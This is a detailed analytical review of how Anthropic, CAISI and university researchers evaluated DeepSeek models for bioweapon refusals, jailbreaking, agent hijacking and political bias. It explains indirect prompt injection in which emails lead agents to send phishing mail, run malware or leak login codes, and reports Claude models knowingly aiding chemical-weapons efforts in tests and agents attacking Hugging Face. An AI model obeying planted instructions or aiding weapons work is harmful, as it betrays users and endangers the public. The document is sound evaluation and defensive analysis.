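Anthropic said it had tested DeepSeek for information harder to find than the ordinary toxicology in Enkrypt AI's published example of a CBRN answer. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the test to Schneider in an episode of the *ChinaTalk* podcast released on 5 February 2025. The test checks whether a model can produce information about biological weapons that is not on Google or not easy to find in textbooks. Amodei said the DeepSeek model "did the worst of basically any model we'd ever tested" because it had "absolutely no blocks whatsoever" against answering.

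Amodei immediately added, "I don't think today's models are literally dangerous in this way." He thought they might become dangerous later that year or the next, and he advised DeepSeek to take the concern seriously. Quoting the first remark without this one misstates Anthropic's position, because Amodei was criticising a missing safeguard and warning about future models, not claiming that DeepSeek had released something that would help a person make a weapon.

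The claim also conflates a model's ability to produce hard-to-find information, which depends on what it knows, with its refusals, or "blocks". DeepSeek's model came last on refusals, but so would a model that knew no biology and invented an answer to every question. Amodei did not say whether anyone had checked DeepSeek's answers for accuracy.

He gave no model version, method or score. He could have meant either R1 or V3, which DeepSeek had released only weeks before R1. He also did not say which other models Anthropic had tested or how they had done, so it is unclear how much worse DeepSeek's model did than the next worst.

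Elsewhere in the interview, Amodei said that a model's power matters most for security, and that a model that is not very powerful is no cause for concern whether its developer releases the weights or somebody steals them. By that standard, publishing R1's weights was not yet a security problem.

### The submission to the White House

On 6 March 2025, Anthropic sent the White House *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), its proposals for the government's AI Action Plan. The company wrote that in early evaluations R1 had answered most questions about biological weaponization, even when the wording made a malicious purpose clear. It added that DeepSeek "does not demonstrate direct national security-relevant capabilities".

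"Most" is a weaker claim than "absolutely no blocks whatsoever", and Anthropic did not explain the difference. R1 may have refused a few questions, Anthropic may have used a different set of questions, or Amodei may have been speaking loosely.

The detail about malicious intent makes the finding more serious. A vaccine researcher and an attacker can ask the same question about a pathogen, so a model may answer it as an innocent request. That cannot explain an answer to a question that states a harmful purpose. Anthropic did not say how many of the questions stated one.

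In the same submission, Anthropic wrote that its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released ten days earlier, showed "concerning improvements" in its capacity to support aspects of biological weapons development. By Anthropic's account, Claude's capabilities in this area were more worrying than R1's, though R1 had weaker safeguards. The company used both models to argue that the government should be able to test any powerful model quickly.

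### Clark's testimony to Congress

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, gave the first numbers when he testified on 25 June 2025 to the House of Representatives committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). By then DeepSeek had released R1-0528, and Anthropic had tested both it and the original R1. Clark (2025), in *Testimony of Jack Clark*, put both about six months behind the best American models at the time of their release.

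The original R1 scored about 17 out of 100 on a set of tests about designing and acquiring pandemic pathogens, and R1-0528 scored about 22. Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored about 50 and Claude Sonnet 4 more than 80. On most of the other biodefence tests, R1-0528 did no better than a Claude model from October 2024. Clark did not say what score would be dangerous or what a human expert would score on the pathogen tests, so readers can use the scores to compare the models but not to judge how much any of them could help an attacker.

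The update improved R1 more in other areas. Anthropic gave the models ten difficult exercises in finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. R1-0528 solved three of them on every attempt, while the original R1 solved none on more than about 80% of attempts. In a test of speeding up the training of another AI model, the median gain rose from 0.4% to 8.5%, though Clark reported a gain of 200% for Claude Opus 4.

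R1's results were generally weaker than those of its American rivals, and it looked more capable in only one biological result. On the hardest questions in one test about biological weaponization, R1 and the Claude models all outperformed human experts, and R1 outperformed the most recent Claude models. Clark called this interesting but did not explain it. With a small set of hard questions, the result could be chance. Refusals could also have lowered Claude's score, if Anthropic tested the public version and marked refusals as wrong. Anthropic uses "helpful-only" versions of Claude, which lack the usual training to refuse, for some of its biological tests, but Clark did not say whether it did so here.

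Anthropic also tested refusals with 24 expert-level questions about biological weaponization that experts rated as concerning. Clark reported that R1-0528 refused four of them, while two Claude 4 models refused 13 and 12. He described R1-0528 as "significantly below the expected 50% refusal threshold" for such content.

No one mentioned these figures aloud at the hearing. The transcript, House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), records a cruder comparison. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, showed that Claude had declined to write a blog post promoting eating disorders, while DeepSeek had written one. Clark replied that DeepSeek tests its models for agreement with CCP doctrine and "does not do safety interventions beyond that".

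That reply was too strong. DeepSeek's paper on R1 describes a final round of training that rewarded harmless answers. Anthropic's figures are also evidence against it, since a model with no safety training would be unlikely to refuse four questions about biological weapons. Clark had been more careful in his prepared statement, which said only that conformity with CCP doctrine was the main area where Anthropic saw evidence of intervention.

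### The written answers of September 2025

After the hearing, committee members sent written questions. Haley Stevens, a Democrat from Michigan, asked how urgent the threat from models like R1 was and what Congress should do about it. Clark (2025) replied on 10 September in *Questions for the Record*.

Clark wrote that R1 had temporarily narrowed the American lead over Chinese developers from 18 months to six, and that R1-0528 was still about six months behind in most of the areas Anthropic assessed. R1-0528 was better than the original at cybersecurity and modestly better at software engineering. It had made limited progress in biodefence, where it performed comparably to the original. The R1 models "did not possess capabilities that would create materially new national security risks". But they often complied with harmful requests, including some about biological weapons, and Clark repeated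 the 24-question result as his example. He also reported a consistent bias in favour of the CCP.

In a later answer, Clark wrote that an uninhibited model like R1-0528 "could enhance threat actor workflows" by giving help that a properly safeguarded model would refuse. This is consistent with his finding of no new risk if people can already get such help elsewhere. He did not say how much time or effort it would save threat actors. He also did not mention the weaponization questions on which R1 had beaten Claude, although they seem relevant to what Stevens had asked.

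Seven months after the podcast, Anthropic's view of DeepSeek's capabilities had not changed, but Amodei's forecast that models might soon become dangerous had begun to look right about Anthropic's own. Perrigo reported in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that the company released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger protections because the model had advised novices on producing biological weapons more effectively than earlier models. Anthropic called this a precaution and said it could not clearly rule out the risk. A researcher who had led similar testing at OpenAI wrote in Lawfare that we can "no longer count on AI systems being too weak to be dangerous", and asked what would happen when a "DeepSeek for bioweapons" was widely available. R1-0528, released the same month as Opus 4, was not such a model according to Anthropic's tests.

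### How strong the 24-question result is

The table gives the counts from Clark's answers. He did not say which Claude 4 model refused 13 questions and which refused 12. The *p*-values compare each Claude model with R1-0528.

| Model | Refused | Did not refuse | Refusal rate | 95% interval | Unpaired *p* | Paired *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-0528 | 4 | 20 | 17% | 5–37% | – | – |
| One Claude 4 model | 13 | 11 | 54% | 33–74% | 0.015 | 0.004 to 0.049 |
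| The other Claude 4 model | 12 | 12 | 50% | 29–71% | 0.03 | 0.008 to 0.077 |

The unpaired values come from Fisher's exact test, which treats the two models' results as if they came from separate sets of questions. Here the models apparently answered the same 24, so a paired test is more appropriate. It ignores the questions on which two models behaved alike and looks only at those on which they differed. Let *b* be the number of questions that Claude refused and R1-0528 did not, and *c* the number that R1-0528 refused and Claude did not. For the Claude model with 13 refusals,

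*b* − *c* = 13 − 4 = 9,

but *b* and *c* themselves depend on how far the refusals overlapped, and Anthropic has not published the results for individual questions. If Claude also refused all four of the questions that R1-0528 refused, then *b* is 9 and *c* is 0. A fair coin would give a split that uneven about 0.4% of the time:

2 × 0.5⁹ ≈ 0.004.

If the two models refused entirely different questions, the split is 13 to 4, and *p* rises to 0.049. The same calculation for the Claude model with 12 refusals gives a *p* between 0.008 and 0.077. The low end of each range is more likely, because Claude would probably also have refused any question alarming enough for R1-0528 to refuse.

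R1-0528 therefore probably refused less often than the Claude models, but the size of the difference is very uncertain. Its true refusal rate on questions like these could be anywhere from 5% to over a third. There may also be fewer than 24 independent cases, if several questions covered the same pathogen or step.

R1-0528 scored clearly below Clark's 50% threshold. A model with a one-half probability of refusing each question would refuse four or fewer out of 24 only about once in 1,300 tries. But Clark did not say how the threshold was chosen. One Claude model scored exactly 50% and the other scored one question higher, so the threshold would look more objective if Anthropic had published it before running the test.

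Clark did not say how many times Anthropic asked each question, or how it scored an answer that declined the dangerous part of a question and explained the rest. Both choices affect the counts. If Anthropic asked each question only once, R1-0528 might have refused two or six on another run.

The figures cover only R1-0528. Clark wrote that both R1 models rarely refused, but he gave no count for the January version. The figures therefore can't show whether DeepSeek's update changed how often the model refused.

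### How often Claude refused

Stevens assumed in her question that American models like Claude "consistently refuse those same requests". Clark gave figures showing that one Claude model did not refuse 11 of the 24 questions and the other did not refuse 12, but he did not point out that these figures conflicted with her assumption.

Claude's results have a few possible explanations. The questions may have had legitimate uses in medicine or defence and been less dangerous than "concerning" suggests, which would also make R1-0528's 20 non-refusals less alarming. Claude may have answered in general terms and left out details that would help an attacker, while R1-0528 answered in full. Or Claude may have given real help with about half of a set of dangerous questions, in which case its safeguards were much weaker than Stevens believed. Anthropic could settle this by publishing expert ratings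 of the answers without the answers themselves.

The comparison also depends on whether the extra safeguards Anthropic launched with Opus 4 were active during the test, which Clark did not say. The public version may have blocked more than these counts suggest if the safeguards were off. If they were on, the test compared Claude and its safeguards with R1-0528 alone.

Anthropic has since reported other lapses in its own models. In certain tests where Claude operated a computer, Opus 4.5 and 4.6 knowingly gave small amounts of support to efforts to develop chemical weapons, according to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026). This is another reason to doubt that Claude refuses consistently, but it isn't evidence about the 24 questions, because it involved later models, a different kind of weapon and a different test.

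### A competitor with a rare test

Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and wanted the US government to restrict China's access to AI chips. In the interview where he described the test, Amodei told Schneider that the United States should stop selling China the H20, an Nvidia chip that was then legal to export. In its March submission, Anthropic asked for controls on the same chip shortly after its paragraph on R1. In September, Clark presented the 24-question result and then asked Congress to keep DeepSeek from "the infrastructure it needs to surpass U.S. AI developers".

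OpenAI, another competitor, also complained about DeepSeek in its submission to the White House that March. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic raise alarm over China's Deepseek*, OpenAI focused on political and economic threats, such as the Chinese government's access to user data, and Anthropic on biological weapons. OpenAI's complaint therefore does not corroborate Anthropic's test.

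Anthropic's account is more credible because it kept saying R1 was not dangerous, which a company that only wanted to frighten Congress would have left out. But the finding also partly served Anthropic's interests, because DeepSeek lagging behind could be taken as evidence that export controls work. Clark made that argument, attributing DeepSeek's slow progress to a shortage of chips. The most awkward figures for Anthropic are the refusal counts for its own models, which it had no obvious reason to invent.

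Few other organisations could have run such a test. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, reviewed biological testing by eight AI developers for the research organisation Epoch AI. They found no published information on whether DeepSeek, xAI, Mistral or Alibaba had done any. Anthropic reported ten biological evaluations for Claude Opus 4, more than any other developer reported for its models.

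The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), which compares seven developers, lists only Anthropic as having run a bioweapons trial with human participants, though Ho and Berg also mention an earlier one for Meta's Llama 3. In Anthropic's trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some groups had only basic internet resources, while others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Clark gives figures for R1 without mentioning human participants.

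Ho and Berg also note that the public rarely learns how one developer's model does on another developer's private tests, as it did with Anthropic's results for R1. They warn that developers have an incentive to test their own models too little or to understate what they find, because a bad result means more safety work, and that developers testing a competitor's model have a reason to exaggerate. They suggest placing more trust in third parties such as CAISI, the UK AI Security Institute, SecureBio and the RAND Corporation. Clark conceded that Anthropic's national security expertise was limited compared with the government's and asked Congress to fund CAISI, which published its own test of DeepSeek's biology safeguards later that month.

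### Secret questions and checkable results

Anthropic has good reasons not to publish the questions. An attacker could use expert questions about biological weapons to learn which problems matter. Clark also argued that developers can train for a public test, and he said that R1-0528 had seemed close to the best models on some public tests but not on Anthropic's private ones. A developer who knew the 24 questions could likewise train a model to refuse them without making it any more likely to refuse similar questions.

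These reasons don't justify withholding everything else. Ho and Berg found that developers often leave out details that would be harmless to publish, such as the range of possible scores. They cite Anthropic's trial with human participants, in which people using only the internet scored 25%. Anthropic set one threshold for significant additional risk at five times that score, or 125%, and readers cannot tell whether such a score is possible.

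Anthropic has shown that it can publish more without revealing test questions. Its technical report on Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 includes results on a private set of "creative biology" questions from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. Opus 4 had a mean score of 0.45 and Sonnet 4 had 0.37, each with a margin of 0.08. Taking the best of 30 attempts at each question raised the scores to 0.81 and 0.74. Anthropic also says that nobody has yet measured how people do on the test, although SecureBio expects experts to score about 10%, and that it is unclear what score should count as a pass.

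For the 24 questions, a similar account could include:

- a table of which numbered questions each model refused, without their text, so that readers could run the paired test;
- how Anthropic chose the questions, and whether they came from a larger set;
- the number of attempts per question, the temperature and any system prompt;
- the rule for scoring partial refusals, and how often two reviewers agreed;
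- whether Claude's extra safeguards were on, and how DeepSeek's model was hosted;
- the result for the original R1.

Outsiders would still have to trust Anthropic's scoring. To avoid this, the company could give the questions in confidence to CAISI or the UK institute, which could test the same models and publish only the counts. Anthropic could also publish a cryptographic hash of the question file, a short code that reveals none of the text but changes if anyone edits it. An auditor could later use the hash to confirm that the questions were the original 24. Anyone can keep a copy of the R1-0528 weights, but the full comparison can be repeated only while Anthropic keeps the two Claude models available.

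## The US government's evaluation by CAISI

CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek's models on 30 September 2025, three weeks after Clark sent Congress his written answers. Unlike Cisco, Enkrypt AI and Anthropic, CAISI has nothing to sell, but it answers to a government that ordered the tests and wants American AI companies to win.

### The assignment and the models

America's AI Action Plan, which the Trump administration released in July 2025, directs CAISI to study China's most capable AI models and publish the results. According to NIST, the plan also tasks CAISI with assessing the capabilities of "U.S. and adversary AI systems", the adoption of foreign systems, the state of international competition, and the security vulnerabilities and foreign influence that might come from using adversaries' AI. The term "adversary" therefore came from CAISI's assignment rather than from its test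 results.

CAISI tested the original R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, a later model that was DeepSeek's best at the time. It compared them with four American models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Of these four, only gpt-oss has open weights. CAISI used 19 benchmarks, a mix of public ones and private ones it had built with universities and other federal agencies. Thirteen of the 19 measured performance.

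NIST's summary gives only the main results. More detailed figures from the full report, *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models*, appear in press accounts, mostly Ticong (2025), *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, and Cybernews' *DeepSeek popularity raises concerns*. The press figures are a little less trustworthy because one differs slightly from NIST's.

### Agent hijacking

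An AI agent is a model connected to tools, such as an email account or a command line, so that it can carry out tasks. Agents have to read text from strangers, which attackers can exploit. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the morning's email, and one message tells the agent to forward the user's login code to an outside address. The model receives the user's request and the attacker's instruction as one stream of text and has to work out which to follow. If it forwards the code, the attacker has hijacked it. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* also calls this indirect prompt injection.

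Unlike a jailbreak, which the user carries out, a hijacking is an attack on the user. It therefore matters even to people who have no wish to misuse R1. Running a private copy does not protect them, because malicious emails still reach them.

CAISI used a simulated environment to test whether agents could be hijacked. It gave each agent a task for a user, exposed it to malicious instructions designed to derail that task, and recorded whether it followed them. According to NIST, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and sent users' login details to the attacker. Agents built on R1-0528, which NIST calls DeepSeek's most secure model, followed the malicious instructions 12 times as often on average as the American frontier models.

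The table shows the published results of both security tests and who reported them.

| Test | DeepSeek result | American result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacking, average | R1-0528: 12 times the American rate | "frontier models", no rate given | NIST |
| Hijacking, theft of two-factor login codes | R1: 37% | 4% | Ticong |
| Hijacking, phishing emails | V3.1: 48% | GPT-5: 0% | Cybernews |
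| Jailbreaking | R1-0528: 94% | "reference models": 8% | NIST |
| Jailbreaking | DeepSeek models: 95–100% | 5–12% | Ticong |

The "12 times" figure has the same weakness as Enkrypt AI's "11 times", since a ratio says little without the rates behind it. Some limits follow from arithmetic. No agent can obey more than 100% of the malicious instructions, so if CAISI divided one average rate by another, the American average was at most

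100% ÷ 12 ≈ 8.3%.

The attacks therefore rarely succeeded against the American models, but their success rate against R1-0528 could have been anything from a few per cent to nearly 100%. The two results for single tasks are more useful. R1 tried to steal the login codes in 37% of tests, about nine times the American models' rate of roughly 4%. No ratio can be calculated for phishing because GPT-5's rate was zero. For a business that lets an agent handle its email, the 48% rate is more relevant than any ratio.

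NIST's summary and Ticong's article omit the number of tests and which American models went into each average. NIST uses "frontier models" for hijacking and "reference models" for jailbreaking, which suggests two different groups. GPT-5 was clearly in the hijacking test, and Claude Opus 4 probably was, but GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss may not count as frontier models.

GPT-5's score of zero applies only to the attacks that CAISI tried. CAISI had warned in an earlier post that testers need to design attacks for each model. An upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted the old hijacking attacks much better than its predecessor, but the success rate rose sharply when CAISI wrote new attacks for that model. In a later public competition, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 frontier models, and CAISI reports that every model was hijacked at least once.

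The competition also showed that attacks that beat a robust model often worked on weaker ones, but the reverse was less likely. A test that relies on well-known attacks may therefore make the gap between DeepSeek and its rivals look wider than it would be against a skilled attacker who targets each model separately, though the order of the models would probably stay the same.

### Jailbreaking

In the other security test, CAISI combined overtly malicious requests with a common jailbreaking technique. R1-0528 responded to 94% of them, compared with 8% for the American reference models. According to Ticong, the requests covered phishing and the steps for making malware.

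NIST does not give R1's rate. R1 presumably did no better than R1-0528, since NIST calls the update DeepSeek's most secure model. Ticong's range would put R1's rate at 95% or higher, but that range doesn't fit NIST's 94% for R1-0528. Ticong may have taken the range from a breakdown by topic or made a small mistake, but neither would change the conclusion.

The missing sample size matters less here than for hijacking, because even a small sample would show a clear difference between the models. Suppose CAISI used only 30 requests, the number in a cyber test it ran in 2026. If R1-0528 answered 28 of them, the 95% confidence interval would be 78% to 99%. If an American model answered two, its interval would be 1% to 22%.

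NIST's summary has no figure for the same requests without the jailbreak. It includes how often the models responded but not how useful the responses were, a gap that CAISI addressed in its later work.

R1-0528's result agrees with Cisco's finding that R1 was easy to jailbreak and shows that the May update had not fixed the problem. It also complements Anthropic's test, in which R1-0528 refused four of 24 questions about biological weapons, because CAISI and Anthropic used different requests on different subjects.

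### Why gpt-oss matters

R1-0528 differs from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 in two ways that could affect how easy it is to jailbreak. DeepSeek trained it differently and also published its weights, so anyone can run it without a company's filters. OpenAI trained gpt-oss and published its weights too, so testing that model helps separate the effect of training from the effect of filters. If gpt-oss had been as easy to jailbreak as R1-0528, the missing filters would be a good explanation for the gap between R1-0528 and the closed models. If it resisted jailbreaks about as well as GPT-5, the developer's training would have to account for most of that gap.

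gpt-oss is also a good match in capability. In scores that CAISI republished in December 2025, it solved 42.6% of the software problems in SWE-Bench Verified, against 44.6% for R1-0528, and 72.9% of a set of competition mathematics problems, against 73.3%. It did better on computer security and worse on graduate-level science. A large difference in refusals between these two models would be hard to blame on one of them being much cleverer.

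NIST's summary does not list a separate security result for gpt-oss. Ticong gives a range of 5–12% for "U.S. models." If that range includes gpt-oss, an open-weight American model answered at most 12% of the requests, while an open-weight Chinese model of similar ability answered 94%. That would be strong evidence that training, rather than openness, made the difference. If the range covers only GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, it doesn't show whether openness matters.

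Other evidence on gpt-oss is less favourable. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Eric Hartford, a developer who makes uncensored models, calls the larger version "hilariously easy to jailbreak" but gives no figures. Cisco tested the smaller version alongside V3.1 and six other open-weight models and described the group as profoundly susceptible to manipulation. Attacks spread over several messages succeeded two to ten times as often as single-message attacks. gpt-oss may therefore resist a standard jailbreak in one message but fail in a longer conversation.

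Anyone can alter the weights of gpt-oss, as with R1, so even a clear result for gpt-oss would apply only to the version OpenAI released.

### Testing weights against testing a service

Ticong writes that CAISI ran the models' weights locally instead of using the developers' APIs. This can only be true of the open-weight models, because OpenAI and Anthropic have not published the weights of GPT-5, GPT-5-mini or Claude Opus 4. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is more precise. CAISI accessed the OpenAI and Anthropic models through cloud services, but downloaded the Chinese models from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers. It warned that the Chinese companies' own APIs might give different results, especially in tests of security and safeguards.

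The arrangement puts DeepSeek at a disadvantage in the jailbreaking test, because the closed American models may have had filters while the DeepSeek weights had none. The filter on DeepSeek's official service might have blocked some of R1-0528's responses, so that customers saw fewer than the 94% measured in the test. That filter would probably have made less difference to hijacking, because DeepSeek built it to catch harmful questions from users, and a hijacker's instructions arrive inside a document or an email.

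Running the weights also has advantages. The files don't change, so another laboratory can repeat the test on the same model years later. DeepSeek cannot update the model during the test or treat a government tester differently from other customers. The results also apply directly to anyone who downloads R1 or rents it from a host that adds no filter, and DeepSeek cannot protect these users.

The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that Fangcun AI, a safety group in Beijing, instead used DeepSeek's public API to run 34 evaluations of a much later model, V4.1 Flash. The results show how the model behaves for API customers, but a private copy of the weights could behave differently. A complete evaluation would test both and report the difference, which would show how much effect the filter has.

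### Capability, cost and political narratives

The best American model beat V3.1 on almost every benchmark, with the widest gaps in software engineering and computer security. On Cybench, a set of security challenges, CAISI gives GPT-5 73.5%, V3.1 40.0% and R1 16.7%. The gap was much smaller on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, where Claude Opus 4 scored 90.2% and V3.1 scored 89.0%. NIST reports that one American model, GPT-5-mini, was 35% cheaper on average than V3.1 for similar performance, and Cybernews adds that it was significantly cheaper on 11 of the 13 performance benchmarks. The comparison covers the total cost of completing a task, so a model with a low price per token can still be more expensive if it needs more tokens. To test for political narratives, CAISI asked 190 open-ended questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's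 *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. NIST reports that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. The rates were fairly low: Ticong gives 5% for V3.1 in English and 12% in Chinese, against 2–3% for the American models. CAISI ran the weights itself, so these answers came from the model's training and not from a filter on DeepSeek's servers.

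### "Adversary AI"

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes NIST, introduced the report as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI". He said it was clear that "American AI dominates" and that the results showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". The South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) attributed the phrase "adversary AI" to the report. On NIST's page, the phrase appears in Lutnick's statement and the description of CAISI's mandate, while the key findings refer to DeepSeek and PRC models.

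The measurements support part of what Lutnick said. DeepSeek's models lagged behind the American ones, and an agent built on one of them was much easier to hijack. But CAISI tested models from only one foreign company, so its results cannot show that foreign AI in general is dangerous. The American models came from two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic.

The security results also have little to do with an adversary state. When an agent built on V3.1 sends a phishing email, the danger comes from whoever planted the instruction, who could be a criminal in any country. DeepSeek's nationality matters more for the model's political answers and for the privacy of data on the company's servers. CAISI tested downloaded weights, so its results don't cover that privacy risk.

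Some officials also fear that Chinese models contain backdoors. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* notes that there is no solid evidence of this. It also describes an experiment that weakens the worry about political influence. CTGT, an AI company in San Francisco, trained a new model on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash. The DeepSeek model had claimed there was no evidence of Uyghur detention camps, but the new model said the evidence showed they existed. The experiment shows that censorship doesn't always carry over to a model trained this way, though it may in other cases.

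NIST's claims about adoption also need careful reading. It lists adoption among the areas where DeepSeek lags, but reports that downloads of DeepSeek models rose by nearly 1,000% from January 2025. Both can be true, because R1 was released that month and the count started low. A later CAISI comparison gives a better idea of scale. A month after its release, Kimi K2 Thinking, another Chinese model, had 10% as many downloads as R1 and less than 5% as many as gpt-oss at the same age, so gpt-oss had more than twice as many first-month downloads as R1.

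The roles that Lutnick described were reversed in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. During the attack, Hugging Face turned to a Chinese open-weight model because the guardrails on another American company's model made it of little use for defence. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) argued that assumptions about national origin would obscure the lesson of this incident. A model that refuses fewer requests can be more useful to defenders for the same reason that it is more useful to attackers.

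### The published criticism

Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) quoted a supporter who said the evaluation confirmed long-standing warnings that Chinese models were "easier to subvert". Hartford made the most detailed attack, calling the evaluation a "political hit piece". He discloses that he makes uncensored models, so he has a stake in how people regard open weights. Some of his objections are much better than others.

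He is right that CAISI showed no backdoor, spyware or malicious code in DeepSeek's weights, but NIST's summary doesn't claim that it found any. The phrase "exfiltrated user login credentials" is easy to misread as spying by the model's maker. In the test, the agents sent the credentials to a simulated attacker who had tricked them.

Hartford also accuses NIST of blurring the difference between DeepSeek's app, which sends data to China, and a private copy, which sends nothing. NIST's summary does put download counts next to a national security warning without explaining which users face which risk. However, he proposes running the weights locally and watching the network to confirm that "zero packets" leave the machine. That works for a chat model with no tools, but an attacker can trick an agent with email access into sending data out, which is the risk CAISI measured.

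CAISI did compare DeepSeek with another open model, gpt-oss, so the claim that it did not is wrong. Hartford himself mentions how easy he finds gpt-oss to jailbreak. It is fair to object, though, that CAISI left out Llama and Mistral. In Cisco's January test, the open-weight Llama 3.1 did almost as badly as R1. With more open models in the comparison, readers could have judged whether DeepSeek was unusually weak or typical of models that people can download.

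Hartford also wanted a comparison with early American models such as GPT-3. Such a comparison is relevant to judging DeepSeek as a developer, because R1 was about seven months older than GPT-5, but not to choosing a model in September 2025. Cisco's attack had succeeded against GPT-4o on 86% of requests, so some leading American models had also been easy to jailbreak not long before. R1-0528's results can't be excused by its age, however, because it came out in the same month as Claude Opus 4.

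He objects that CAISI's test of political bias covered only Chinese narratives. This is a fair objection, because CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeat the Chinese government's claims more often than American models do, but did not test whether the American models are neutral on other subjects.

His complaint about secret benchmarks is partly right. As with Anthropic's 24 questions, there are good reasons for secrecy, but outsiders have to trust the scoring. CAISI's jailbreaks were apparently public, so other researchers could run a similar test without access to the requests CAISI used.

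Hartford is mistaken about cost. He writes that DeepSeek's models "allegedly cost more per token", but CAISI compared the cost of whole tasks. He also writes that NIST provided no methodology, but Cybernews quotes the report's reason for choosing GPT-5-mini, which was that it was "in a similar performance class". Cybernews makes a better objection, that the headline claim depends on a single pair of models.

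### How CAISI's tests changed

CAISI's next evaluation of a Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking in December 2025, covered capability and censorship. CAISI had expanded its set of political questions and asked them in English, Chinese, Spanish and Arabic. It warned readers not to compare the new scores with those in the DeepSeek report, but it also retested R1 and R1-0528 on the new set. It found that R1-0528 was the most censored Chinese model it had tested.

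Its page on DeepSeek V4 Pro, published in May 2026, reports capability and cost but has no results for refusals, jailbreaks or hijacking. CAISI (2026) had by then adopted a more careful way of measuring how far one model lags another. It borrows a method from school testing that estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question together. A model with ability *θ* solves a task of difficulty *δ* with probability

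*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*θ* − *δ*)).

On CAISI's scale, V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which means GPT-5.5 has roughly 13 times V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, V4 Pro would succeed about 7% of the time. CAISI put V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, which addresses a common suspicion that a tester with an interest in the outcome will pick the benchmarks that favor it afterward.

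NIST's headline that DeepSeek lagged on cost was out of date within eight months. V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American match, on five of seven benchmarks, and ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. CAISI published this reversal, which is a good reason to trust its measurements more than the statements that accompanied them.

CAISI tested safeguards again in July 2026, when it assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai. To test for hijacking, it placed attacks in the emails, calendar events and documents of a simulated office and tried 31 public attacks on each model. It chose the best attack on one set of scenarios and then measured that attack's success rate on another. Reporting the best score from the first set would usually exaggerate how well the attack works. For example, if each of 31 attacks really works 5% of the time and a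 tester tries each on 20 scenarios, the chance that at least one appears to work 15% of the time or more is about 91%.

None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system that searches for attacks suited to each model, as its earlier post had recommended. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks longer than the other open-weight models, but not as long as the closed American ones. The result is evidence against treating a weakness in DeepSeek's models as a trait of Chinese AI.

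CAISI tested jailbreaking with 30 malicious cyber requests, using whichever of 30 public jailbreaks was most effective on each model. It scored how often the model complied and how much relevant detail each response contained, which it measured by checking for keywords specific to the question. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. A jailbroken model may give a long reply with little relevant detail, and readers couldn't tell this from the word "responded" in the 2025 summary.

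The assessment also showed a weakness in tests that use only openly malicious requests. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks that required developing working exploits for known software flaws, with up to 300 turns for each. The tasks had no malicious framing, and the model never refused. A model trained to detect stated bad intentions can score well on openly malicious requests and still develop exploits for anyone who doesn't state their intentions.

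CAISI judged GLM-5.2's computer security ability to be similar to that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which came out four months before GLM-5.2. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found the same on 70 tasks of its own. Ability matters when interpreting any refusal test, because a refusal prevents more harm when the model could have done the job well.

Most importantly, CAISI now calls its results a lower bound on misuse, because they measure only what people can get through prompts, and users of open weights can also remove the model's refusals. This matters much more for a model like GLM-5.2, which does well in the tests, than for R1-0528, which already answered 94% of jailbroken requests.

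CAISI also added sensitive questions about biology, the subject on which Anthropic had criticised R1. GLM-5.2 answered them more often and in more detail than the American models, but less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested. This score, too, covers compliance and detail. CAISI states that the benchmark does not assess accuracy, so a wrong answer would count against a model as much as an equally detailed correct one.

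## University tests with published methods

In early 2025, university researchers compared R1 with V3, DeepSeek's non-reasoning model. None of the company or government tests included this comparison, so they left open whether learning to reason had made DeepSeek's model less likely to refuse. Most of the university researchers used public benchmarks or published their own data, so others can check much of their work.

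### A test of the 70B distilled model

Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues (2025), in *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1*, produced one of the earliest results. The team, from Mondragon University and the University of Seville, used its own program to write unsafe requests on 14 subjects in six writing styles with five forms of persuasion. It wrote three requests for each combination:

14 × 6 × 5 × 3 = 1,260.

The DeepSeek model gave unsafe responses to 151 of the test prompts (12%). OpenAI's o3-mini, a small reasoning model not yet released at the time, did so for 15 (1.2%).

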